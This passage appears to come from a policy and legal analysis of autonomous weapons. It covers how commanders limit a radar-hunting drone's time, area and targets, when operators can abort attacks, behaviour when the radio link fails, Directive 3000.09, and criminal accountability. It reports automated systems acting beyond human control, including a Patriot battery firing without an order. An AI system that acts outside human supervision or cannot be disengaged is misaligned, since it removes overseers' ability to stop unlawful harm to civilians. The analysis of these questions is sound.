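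Staff officers next estimate collateral damage, the military term for incidental harm to civilians and their property. They measure the distance from the target to the nearest person or object that they have not identified as a lawful target. The shorter that distance, the more senior the officer who must approve the attack. A battalion commander might be able to approve a strike on a radar in an empty field, while a strike on one beside a farmhouse might need a general's approval. The estimate determines who must decide whether the harm would be excessive, but as Schmitt and Thurnher point out, it doesn't settle that question.

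This procedure is harder to apply to a weapon that searches. With an ordinary bomb, the staff measure from a known target, but nobody knows in advance where the drone will find its radar. The staff could instead program the drone not to attack within 500 metres of any house. That rules out about 0.79 square kilometres around each house, so 30 farmhouses would remove up to 24 of the 200 square kilometres, or 12%. If there were 300 houses, evenly spread, the drone would have almost nowhere left to attack.

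Cooper also wants everyone involved in the decision to understand the basics of the weapon, and a specialist to take part whenever a commander decides to use it. The specialist might know, for instance, that this drone's estimate of its own position drifts by 200 metres under jamming, in which case the circles would have to be wider.

### A convoy enters the area

Before launch, the staff check the area's only road and find it empty. An hour and ten minutes into the mission, 12 buses full of civilians drive in.

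If there is no enemy radar near the road, the drone doesn't attack. It searches for radar signals and the buses don't send any, so the target list protects the buses even if the drone never detects them.

The passengers are in danger if the buses stop next to a roadside radar. A drone that carries only a radio receiver will dive at the radar anyway. If the drone also has a camera and follows Cooper's rule to cancel the attack when unidentified people appear within the warhead's radius, it will turn away if it sees the buses in time. A person might also be able to call off the attack if someone has noticed the convoy and the radio link works. Otherwise, the passengers' lives depend on what the commander decided before launch.

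Their deaths would not automatically make the attack unlawful, because the legal test is what the commander could have expected. But she would have a poor defence if an intelligence officer had told her that a nearby town was about to evacuate. She would also have to explain why she chose two hours if 30 minutes would have been enough.

A commander has more to check before a longer mission. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can cover 100 kilometres in two hours, so her staff can learn little about who will be in the area at the end of a two-hour mission by looking only at the area itself. They would also need to check the roads leading to it for 100 kilometres, or for 25 kilometres if the mission lasted 30 minutes.

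It also affects how likely a convoy is to appear. Suppose convoys enter the area at random, on average once every five hours. The chance that at least one arrives during a mission of *t* hours is

1 − e^(−*t*/5)

This comes to about 10% for 30 minutes, 33% for two hours and 91% for 12 hours. Real convoys are less regular, since an offensive can send a whole town's residents onto the road in one morning.

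The commander could send four drones one after another for 30 minutes each, instead of one for two hours. A convoy would be just as likely to arrive during the two hours, but her staff could check the roads before each launch and hold back the next drone if a convoy was approaching. This would require three more launches and might leave gaps in coverage.

Limits also help the enemy. A radar crew who learn that the drones always leave after two hours can switch the radar off and wait. That might not matter in this mission, because a radar that is off can't guide missiles at the aircraft, but it would matter a great deal if the commander needed to destroy the radar.

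### Deciding proportionality in advance

The drone can't judge whether the harm to the passengers would be excessive. Schmitt and Thurnher write that for the immediate future people will make that judgment, by launching the weapon into a particular environment, programming it, or changing its instructions remotely during flight. The commander has to judge before launch whether the harm she expects, anywhere in the area and at any time in the two hours, would be excessive compared with the value of destroying a radar.

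The military value of a target can change quickly. In one example, an attack on a command post that is expected to kill five civilians brings a larger military advantage early in a war than when the enemy is already close to defeat. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is also worth more than destroying one far behind the front.

"LOAC compliance enablers" suggests that a commander could program a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target. It says one civilian death for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. Because circumstances vary, the limit must be either very cautious or adjustable. If destroying a tank would not justify any civilian deaths that day and the commander can't lower the limit, she should not launch the weapon.

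A limit for each target doesn't cap the total, however. A commander who sends 20 weapons against 20 tanks, each with a limit of one civilian death, has accepted up to 20 deaths, so she would also need to consider a limit for the whole operation. Schmitt and Thurnher expect later weapons to adjust the figure themselves, for example by raising it when they find many tanks together. The commander would then be approving a formula and might not foresee every number it could produce.

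They would also let her adjust how much doubt about a target's identity the weapon may accept. More doubt could be reasonable where enemy forces are very active than in a quiet area. This makes sense if the active area also contains few civilian objects, because an uncertain identification there is more likely to be correct. Danger to friendly troops may also give a commander a legal reason to accept more doubt, but it doesn't make the identification more reliable.

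### Cook's test of time, geography and discernment

In *Taming Killer Robots* (2019), Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, turned similar limits into a test for lawyers and officials who review new weapons. Cook wanted to make "meaningful human control" somewhat more concrete, because many people in the international debate support this standard but it has no generally accepted definition.

Reviewers would ask how long the weapon can still strike after people lose the ability to call it off. They would then look at the size of the area and what is in it. The last factor is "discernment", or how well the weapon can tell targets and circumstances apart and how much it has to establish before it attacks. A weapon that does badly on one or two factors must do well on the rest.

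| Weapon | Time without human control | Area | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | No limit | A few feet for each mine, but troops usually lay many over a wide area | None |
| AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile | Several minutes | Within about 100 km of launch, high in the air | Tracks the aircraft the pilot chose |
| ACTUV, a planned American submarine hunter | Up to 90 days | Potentially huge stretches of ocean | Unknown when Cook wrote, but presumably narrow |
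| Radar-hunting drone in the example | Two hours, if it has no radio link | 200 square km of open country | Recognises two types of radar, but not people |

The drone's two hours are realistic, since the Israeli Harpy can search for up to two and a half hours beyond its operator's control. Cook thinks the missile does well and the mine usually fails. He cites more than 23,000 deaths in Afghanistan since 1979 from mines left by Soviet forces. Mines might pass if troops laid them only where there were no civilians and removed them once the fighting ended or civilians began to return.

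The submarine hunter falls in between. Cook would improve it by making it surface regularly to contact an operator, shrinking its patrol area, or narrowing its target list. A commander could probably order all of these changes without a new design, so the test is useful to her as well as to the reviewer.

Cook gives no scores or weights, and he concedes that states would probably exploit the grey area. He replies that proportionality is just as vague and that lawyers are used to weighing several factors together. That is a fair answer, but the factors affect one another. The longer a weapon searches, the less likely it is that an area that was empty at launch is still empty. Reviewers who assessed time and geography separately could approve a combination that is riskier than either factor looks on its own.

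### Deveraux's principles for the US Army

American policy gives commanders little practical guidance on any of this. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without explaining what a commander must do before launching a weapon.

Deveraux proposes four principles, which are not Army policy. "Certification" means trained, formally qualified specialists plan and run the missions. "Authority" means written policy states which commanders may release which weapons, and "restrictions" are the limits on the weapons' use. "Accountability" requires units to investigate mistakes and share what they learn, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

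Staff would use a checklist to set the restrictions. They would set flight paths, attack areas and the longest time the weapon may operate without human contact. They would also adjust the permitted targets for each phase of the operation and record why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon, for instance because the enemy is jamming radio links. Deveraux prefers the checklist to strict general rules. A rule that allowed attacks only on easily recognised equipment, such as air defences and tracked vehicles, would address the most pressing international concerns but make the weapons less useful.

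Deveraux also warns against reserving approval for the most senior leaders. A division or a larger headquarters might control weapons that fly deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could release less controversial ones. Cooper's procedure instead bases the approval level on how close civilians are. A drone sent deep into an empty desert would need a senior officer's approval under Deveraux's scheme, but perhaps only a junior officer's under Cooper's. An army could apply both rules and follow whichever requires the more senior officer.

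Deveraux's more contentious claim is that a launch requires no human judgment beyond a lawful planning process carried out by trained staff. He builds on CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a think-tank paper by Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary. Work argues that human judgment is sufficient if the attack follows from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. He adds that whoever authorises it must know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present.

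Good planning procedures can still produce a bad limit, as one of Deveraux's examples shows. In it, loitering munitions watch a main supply route that enemy forces have to use, and they may attack any fuel tanker or group of three or more vehicles. Fleeing families and aid agencies also drive in groups of that size, so this rule would probably lead to unlawful attacks on a road with both civilian and military traffic. It could be acceptable if the commander had strong evidence that only the military used the road while the munitions were active. Deveraux elsewhere suggests allowing such weapons to attack only armoured or tracked vehicles, which is much safer.

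Deveraux acknowledges that strikes like these could happen without anyone knowing, and recommends using surveillance to check afterwards. If the check took two days, the weapons could repeat the mistake on the second night.

### How much influence does the commander have?

The commander in the example chooses the drone's area, hours and targets, and can decide not to launch it. Any of these choices could save the people on the buses, so Corn's claim that field commanders "will have very little influence" on how an autonomous weapon fights is too strong for the radar-hunting drone, as it was for the Phalanx.

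Corn could reply that officials should set most of the limits before the weapon reaches the commander. He accepts that proportionality is only a "minimal concern" for a weapon that its users may send only where there are few or no civilians. But a procurement official who rules out cities in general can't know that a particular village will fill with refugees on a given day, whereas the commander may know this before launch.

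The commander's influence shrinks as missions get longer, because her information gets older. The CNAS paper describes an American anti-ship missile of the 1980s that flew towards a ship's estimated position and then searched the area the ship could have reached in the meantime. If a ship travels at speed *v* for a time *t*, that area is π(*vt*)². A ship making 30 knots could be anywhere within an area of about 707 square nautical miles after half an hour, and 2,827 after an hour. Doubling the delay quadruples the search area, which leaves more room for other ships.

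The Pentagon ran into this problem with the LOCAAS, a small weapon designed after the Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles. It did well in tests, but according to CNAS the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared it would attack the wrong things, especially if the search area or the mission grew. A radio link would have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

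This is only one case, and cost may also have discouraged the adoption of such weapons. Deveraux quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who argues that commanders hesitate to fire an expensive munition unless they already know where the target is. Still, the LOCAAS case supports Corn because it suggests that limits on time and area become less reassuring as they widen, and because officials rejected the weapon before any field commander received it.

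More varied settings have a similar effect. If there are 30 houses in the area, the commander can exclude them all and still have a mission, but if there are 300, she has to cancel it or rely on the machine to tell which attacks are safe. Corn's claim therefore fits a weapon that patrols for three months or fights its way through a town. But an army that trained only its buyers and lawyers to manage the radar-hunting drone would be neglecting the commander, who has the most recent information.

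### Would commanders want such a subordinate?

Corn suspects that many commanders would not want truly autonomous weapons even if the weapons obeyed the law. Under mission command, the US Army's leadership style, a commander explains what she wants to achieve and why, and her subordinates work out how as events unfold. This depends on mutual trust, which she builds by training and leading them. She can't build that trust with a machine whose reasoning she can't shape. Corn calls this a possible "Achilles heel" of autonomous weapons and thinks opponents of the weapons may be pleasantly surprised by how little enthusiasm military leaders show.

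The commander could tell a lieutenant to protect the aircraft from enemy missiles until four o'clock. If the lieutenant sees the buses, he can wait for them to pass. If he finds the radar abandoned, he can look for the missile launcher. The drone would need a rule for each of these cases.

Employment limits are almost the opposite of mission command, because they specify exactly what the machine may attack and where. That may be what a commander wants from a drone that hunts radars. She needs it to behave predictably within its limits, as she expects of an artillery shell, rather than show initiative. Corn's prediction is more plausible for machines that would replace the lieutenant.

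*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December 2026 on guidance for setting up a command for autonomous weapons, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed it. This is evidence of senior officials' enthusiasm for such weapons, but only weak evidence of what a battalion commander would trust.

The commander's trust may depend on whether anyone can explain the weapon's mistakes to her. Deveraux quotes Anthony Pfaff, who directs the War College's Strategic Studies Institute, as arguing that explainability probably matters more than accuracy here, because it lets commanders assess risk and adjust their control measures as conditions change. If she knows that her drone confuses weather radars with missile radars in heavy rain, she can keep it on the ground when it rains, but she can't work out that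 limit from knowing only that the drone is right 99% of the time. Deveraux doubts that modern machine learning can always provide this explainability.

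## Can a person step in after launch?

The commander may not foresee the 12 buses when she sets the drone's area and hours, but someone watching the mission might see them and turn the drone away. Adding an operator and a radio link makes the radar-hunting drone a supervised autonomous weapon, which still picks its own targets and attacks them unless the operator stops it.

### What it takes to stop an attack

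An operator can stop an unlawful attack only if she or the drone's software notices that something is wrong and the radio link works. She also needs enough information to recognise that the attack would be unlawful, enough time to act, and the authority to call it off.

Suppose each of these five conditions holds in nine out of ten cases in which the earlier ones hold. The operator then stops 0.9^5, or 59%, of the attacks she ought to stop. If jamming means that the link works only three times in ten, the figure falls to about 20%. (These numbers and the timings below are invented.)

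Time is often the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the drone's dive lasts 30 seconds. The picture reaches the operator two seconds late, she takes eight seconds to notice the buses and ten to decide, and her command takes two seconds to arrive. The drone can't turn away in the last three seconds. These add up to 25 seconds, so she can stop the attack with five to spare. If she had to ask a superior who took 15 seconds to answer, she would be too late. An army can avoid this delay by letting any operator stop an attack, even if only an officer may order one.

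The margin also disappears if she supervises several drones and two of them dive at the same moment, each at a radar with buses beside it. She has 23 seconds to deal with both and needs 18 seconds for each, so she can save only one group of passengers.

More time doesn't help if her information is wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire at what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill, although he thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him. He had working communications and full authority, but his sources all agreed. An operator who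 sees only the drone's camera picture, with the drone's label on it, is in a similar position. A second source, such as a patrol on the road, would help her more than a second person looking at the same screen.

### When the radio link fails

Designers have to decide what the weapon should do when it receives nothing from its operator. They can program it to stop attacking if it loses a regular signal confirming that she is still connected. This keeps the weapon from attacking after jamming has taken away her veto. But it also lets the enemy protect his radars by jamming the link, which gives commanders a reason to leave this safeguard out.

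A weak link may still carry a command to abort when it can't carry live video, because the command contains far less data. The operator could then call off the attack if the patrol told her about the convoy, even though she could no longer see it herself.

The weapon can hold fire when the link fails. This carries the least risk of an unlawful attack, and the law rarely obliges anyone to attack a lawful target. The military drawback is that the friendly aircraft lose their protection. Holding fire is also only temporary, since the drone will eventually run out of fuel and come down somewhere with a live warhead.

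A drone that loses its radio link can return to base if it can still determine its position. But jamming that cuts the link may also disrupt satellite navigation, and the drone could then carry its warhead over a town or crash on the way home.

Self-destruction keeps the drone out of enemy hands and avoids leaving an unexploded warhead in a field, but the blast and debris can hurt people below. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, so planners would have to choose a safe place for the explosion, and the drone would have to be able to find it.

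The last option is to continue, which creates the greatest difficulty with the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, because nobody can act on new facts. Continuing isn't automatically unlawful, since a commander who has set narrow limits may have good reason to expect no civilians. It also matters what the drone was doing when the link failed. If the operator had chosen a particular radar and the drone was a kilometre away from it, the drone would be carrying out the operator's choice, but if it was still searching, it would be selecting a new target with nobody watching. Programmers could therefore set the drone to finish an attack that a person had approved but not to start another.

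### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy once set much the same limit. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, required that, if communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms attack only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced it, has no equivalent rule.

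The 2023 text drops an explicit instruction to designers about link failure, which is very common, but the change is smaller than it looks. Under that text, a weapon designed to choose its own targets once the link fails counts as autonomous, and senior officials normally have to approve it. The 2012 version also allowed officials to approve autonomous weapons in this way.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
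|---|---|---|
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| An attack the weapon can't complete as intended | If it can't finish in the intended time, it stops or "seeks" operator input before continuing | The intended area and other constraints also count, and it must stop or "obtain" the input |
| Lost communications | Specific rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | No specific rule |
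| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and platforms, but not selecting humans as targets | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and only against equipment |
| Waiver of senior review in urgent need | Can't waive the legal review | The waiver clause has no such exception |

Some of these changes strengthen the policy. The 2023 wording leaves less room for a drone to continue when it requests instructions from its operator and receives no reply, because the drone has sought input but hasn't obtained it. "Sufficient confidence" is a more realistic aim than a guarantee and is close to Corn's idea of compliance confidence.

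The waiver clause is weaker than before, but another paragraph of the 2023 directive still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of these waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a collection of AI laws.

Both versions define failure broadly to include human error, software faults, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. The 2023 version adds that minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not avoiding all risk by never attacking.

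Under the directive's definition, the design of a supervised weapon must let operators stop it in time even if it fails. Jamming is one of the listed causes of failure, so a weapon whose operator loses all control as soon as the enemy jams the link arguably doesn't count as supervised. The radar-hunting drone would need senior review in any case, because the exemption covers defensive weapons and the drone searches for its targets.

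### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design allow the people who launch and operate it to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new version missed an opportunity to clear up the old one's ambiguities. Neither version explains what level is appropriate or who decides. Other militaries use similarly open wording. The British standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

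Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that many people, including Pentagon officials, wrongly believe the directive requires a human in the loop. He says its drafters deliberately left those words out. In his example, a commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches an air-to-air missile where communications don't work. The missile uses image-recognition software to find a target, and nobody can overrule it. Horowitz considers this enough human judgment, because an accountable person made an informed decision before launch.

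That is a natural reading of the main requirement, but the directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Nobody can disengage Horowitz's missile in flight. The Pentagon could perhaps satisfy the principle by withdrawing the remaining missiles after the first one behaves in an unintended way. The directive does require officials to verify before fielding that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct such behaviour, but both measures protect people only from later missiles.

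The text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by early September and requires a review every year. In July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and the 2023 version appears to be the latest one published. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", but it doesn't specify whether the correction must be possible during an attack.

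Congress may also write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise such judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the draft doesn't describe what that judgment would look like. The draft would, however, require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, which could eventually provide some evidence of how often supervision fails.

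### Corn's version of the directive

Corn describes the 2012 directive in ways that don't match its text. He writes that American policy requires "some human involvement in the targeting loop". If he means involvement after launch, he shares the misunderstanding that Horowitz complains about. The directive also leaves judgment to commanders and operators and requires only that the weapon let them exercise it, but Corn paraphrases it as requiring the weapon itself to exercise judgment analogous to a human's.

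The radar-hunting drone would fail Corn's version of the requirement because it compares signals with a list and has nothing like human judgment. It could meet the real requirement if its commander understood it and could choose its area, hours and targets. A machine that reasoned as well as a good lieutenant would meet Corn's version, but it would fail the real requirement if its commander had no say in where or when it fought.

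Corn's paraphrase fits his own proposal better than it does American policy. He was mainly concerned with future weapons that replicate human reasoning, and it makes sense to test the judgment of those machines. For the weapons armies have now, the directive assigns judgment to people, so it would be a mistake to look for it in the software.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system shows that a person's formal power to refuse may achieve little. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

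On March 23, a battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado returning from a mission. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the aircraft didn't respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew fired. Britain's Ministry of Defence found in its 2004 accident summary that the crew had about a minute to decide. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew couldn't get a wider picture of the airspace from other units. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the crew's training had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms.

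This crew had the authority to hold fire but lacked time and an independent source of information, much like the operator who has only the drone's camera.

On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers made ready while the system was in automatic mode. The system then fired, although nobody had ordered it to.

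The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. The board found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties and Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false targets. The board recommended giving operators more control.

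The two shootdowns show that adding a person isn't enough if the army has taught that person to agree with the machine. Two cases are too few to show how often human supervision fails, and the faulty identification equipment might have misled a more sceptical crew as well.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how thoroughly the adviser had supposedly been tested or trained.

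People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If an army gives operators a one-day introduction to AI, the course might therefore move them from distrust to excessive trust. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and trained operators may behave differently.

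*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) studied simulated decisions to kill. Participants briefly saw pictures of people marked as enemies or civilians, then said which they had seen and whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually changed their minds. Their accuracy fell from about 70% in their first answers to about 50% in their final ones, no better than guessing.

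This experiment isolates the problem well because the robot's advice contained no information. It is less useful for predicting how often operators would overrule a good system. If software is right 95% of the time, a person who knows that should usually defer to it, and the difficulty is recognising the 5% of cases where it is wrong.

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be harmed. They played some rounds without AI support and others with advice from an aggressive or a cautious system. The advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either system.

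The cadets' result matters because supervisors usually watch for these cases. A programmer who makes the software more cautious may also make its supervisors more cautious, which could protect civilians. But then the supervisors partly repeat the programmer's choice and are no longer a fully separate check.

### Software that recommends targets

Most of these experiments, and most reports from recent wars, concern software that recommends targets to people. An attack based on a recommendation should not happen until someone approves it, whereas an autonomous weapon's attack goes ahead unless someone stops it. If the operator is distracted or the link fails, the autonomous weapon may still attack.

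The difference shrinks if people approve almost everything. In the earlier referral example, a loose threshold flagged 19 protected objects as targets. A reviewer who checks all 19 and approves 5% lets through about one attack on a protected object, while one who approves 90% lets through about 17. At the higher rate, the system has a person in the loop for every attack but offers little more protection than a weapon with no supervisor. This is one reason to regulate targeting software as part of a weapon, as CSIS proposes, though it doesn't make the software an autonomous weapon under the present definition.

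The best-known evidence about review times comes from Gaza. In *'Lavender'* (2024), the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers described software, called Lavender, that marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

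The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The military has publicly acknowledged using software to help produce targets quickly. The reports of 20-second reviews come from anonymous testimony, and outsiders can't tell how common such reviews were or how many deaths longer ones would have prevented, since commanders separately decided how many civilian deaths to accept.

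If the officers' figures are right, checking all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Twenty-six reviewers working eight hours a day could complete the longer check in a month, and that is a modest number of people for a large military. Ten minutes might still be too short to establish whether someone is a fighter, but the software itself would not have required anyone to decide in 20 seconds.

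There is much less evidence about software in the strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026. Iranian officials reported well over 100 deaths, most of them children. In March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated intelligence. The school's site had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

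The US military confirmed that it used AI tools in the Iran war and said that people made the final targeting decisions. Neither statement shows that software selected the school or that a reviewer relied on its output. An outdated database entry can lead to the same mistake just as easily when no AI is involved. If the reported finding is correct, the missing safeguard was a current check of what the building was, which the law requires whether or not anyone used AI.

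### Where supervision works

Defenders of human supervision can reply that these are mostly cases of bad supervision. A trained operator with few cases and time to examine each one should do much better than a Patriot crew with one minute or an analyst with thousands of names.

The dive calculations support them on time and workload. If the drone has to circle for five minutes after it finds a radar, the operator has time to look at the road, call the patrol and ask a superior. She can also refuse to approve an attack until she has a second source. None of this needs better software, but circling exposes the drone to enemy fire and gives the radar crew time to leave.

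The setting also matters. Horowitz writes that autonomous weapons are easier to use responsibly on a "cleaner" battlefield, and he expects an autonomous tank would need extensive human oversight. Ramos similarly thinks such weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground. Both are expert opinions, and neither cites a measured error rate. Still, their reasoning is plausible, because an operator watching an empty sea has fewer objects to check and more time before the next one appears.

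Horowitz's strongest example is the Phalanx, the ship's gun that Corn contrasted with the landmine. An operator normally controls it directly and switches on its automatic mode when missiles arrive faster than people can handle them. Horowitz says the navy has used it safely for decades, including against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. But in February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse a missile, and some rounds hit the Missouri. And since the gun's safety depends mostly on when its crew switches on automatic mode, its record is weaker evidence that supervision works during an attack.

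The evidence on training is encouraging but incomplete. Horowitz and Kahn found that the bias leveled off among people who knew most about AI, and the Defense Science Board's criticism of the Patriot procedures implies that an army can teach crews to question the software. The 2023 directive already requires the services to certify that operators have learned to exercise appropriate judgment. A convincing test would put experienced operators through many realistic missions, include some errors that the software reports with high confidence, and compare how many they caught after different kinds of training.

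The greater difficulty is that militaries often want autonomous weapons for the missions that are hardest to supervise. Horowitz argues that the United States needs them because it may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Even an operator who does well with clear information, calm conditions and time to think can't step in once the enemy has cut her link to the weapon.

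## Who answers when the safeguards fail?

When an autonomous weapon kills civilians after its operator has lost contact, no single person chose that target, but people wrote the software, approved the weapon and launched it. In 2024 the UN General Assembly added international criminal law to the bodies of law it says apply to such weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*. A prosecutor would still have to prove that one of those people committed a crime.

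Commanders can be guilty of crimes their soldiers commit. Geoffrey Corn would extend this rule to the officials who approve weapons.

### Why commanders answer for their soldiers

Command responsibility takes two forms in Corn's account, and the first is ordinary accomplice liability. A commander who shares her soldiers' criminal purpose and helps them, by acting or by deliberately doing nothing, is guilty along with them. Autonomous weapons don't complicate this form, because a commander who launches a drone to kill villagers is herself guilty of the killing.

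The other form applies to a commander who never wanted the crime. Japanese troops killed many thousands of civilians in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945, and an American military commission sentenced their general, Tomoyuki Yamashita, to death for failing to control them. The charge did not accuse him of ordering the killings. The US Supreme Court refused to overturn the conviction in 1946. Justice Frank Murphy argued in dissent that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and had then blamed him for losing control. A commander might make a similar complaint if the enemy jams their drone.

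Corn traces the "should have known" standard to this decision. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets out a more detailed version. A military commander is liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also result from her failure to control those forces properly. The standard is harder to meet for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

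*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) describes "should have known" as a negligence standard. War crimes normally require intent or knowledge, so commanders can be guilty under a lower standard of fault than the soldiers who did the killing.

Corn values this rule for the incentive it creates. Suppose a lieutenant hears her soldiers joking about beating prisoners. She may go to prison if she ignores it and they later kill a prisoner. If she investigates at once and punishes those responsible, she makes a killing less likely and harder to foresee, which protects her if one happens anyway. Corn thinks most violations grow out of a unit's climate, its orders and its response to early misconduct, all of which a commander can influence.

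She has no such influence over how a truly autonomous weapon assesses targets. The threat of prison can make her careful about where and when she launches it, but can't improve its assessments. Corn therefore wants the threat to fall on the official who approved the weapon, because he thinks that official could have changed how it assesses targets.

### Procurement responsibility and its obstacles

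Corn proposes holding the official who approved a weapon criminally responsible if the weapon violates LOAC and the approval process was "objectively insufficient" to ensure compliance. An official's sincere belief that the tests were good enough would be no defence. Liability would fall on the military or civilian decision-maker rather than on technicians or legal advisers. Corn expects this to make officials cautious about what they approve.

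He concedes that procurement officials rarely command anyone, and that the existing doctrine therefore "will not support the weight" of the change. He replies that the doctrine exists to punish people who culpably fail to prevent foreseeable violations. The official who approves an autonomous weapon is the person best placed to prevent them, so the same reasoning applies to that official.

That is a good argument for a new law, but a prosecutor couldn't rely on it under current law, because the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Scharf and Bazzy are more optimistic about what courts could do. They would have judges treat AI as a "digital subordinate" and developers, procurement officers and operators as its commanders. Their article is mainly about software that recommends targets to people. Even there, effective control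 means a real ability to prevent or punish crimes, and an official who approved a drone three years earlier can't call it back.

Calling the drone a subordinate creates another difficulty, because command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. Laura Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explains that the subordinate must have intended the crime, even if the commander did not, and a machine has no intentions. She also reports a reply by the law professor Jens Ohlin. After the Second World War, courts convicted leaders who had used a bureaucracy to do harm, and Ohlin argues that the convictions rested on the leaders' control over it. On this view, a drone could take the place of the bureaucracy. Dickinson doubts that anyone has such control over a complex weapon, and Ohlin accepts that the commander must at least have been reckless.

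Corn partly avoids the problem by requiring only that the weapon "produces a LOAC violation". But most of the rules on attacks concern what people expected and what precautions they took, so a drone can destroy a protected vehicle without anyone having broken them. Gaeta, in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, examines whether a strike could count as the weapon's own act for both criminal and state responsibility. A legislature could avoid that question by making it an offence to approve a weapon without adequate checks, since the prosecutor would then have to prove only what the official did.

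Even this would not settle who is responsible when several people share a decision. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before it reaches the troops. All three rely on reports by testers, lawyers and contractors. Each could claim to have reasonably trusted the others, and the claim becomes more plausible as more people sign.

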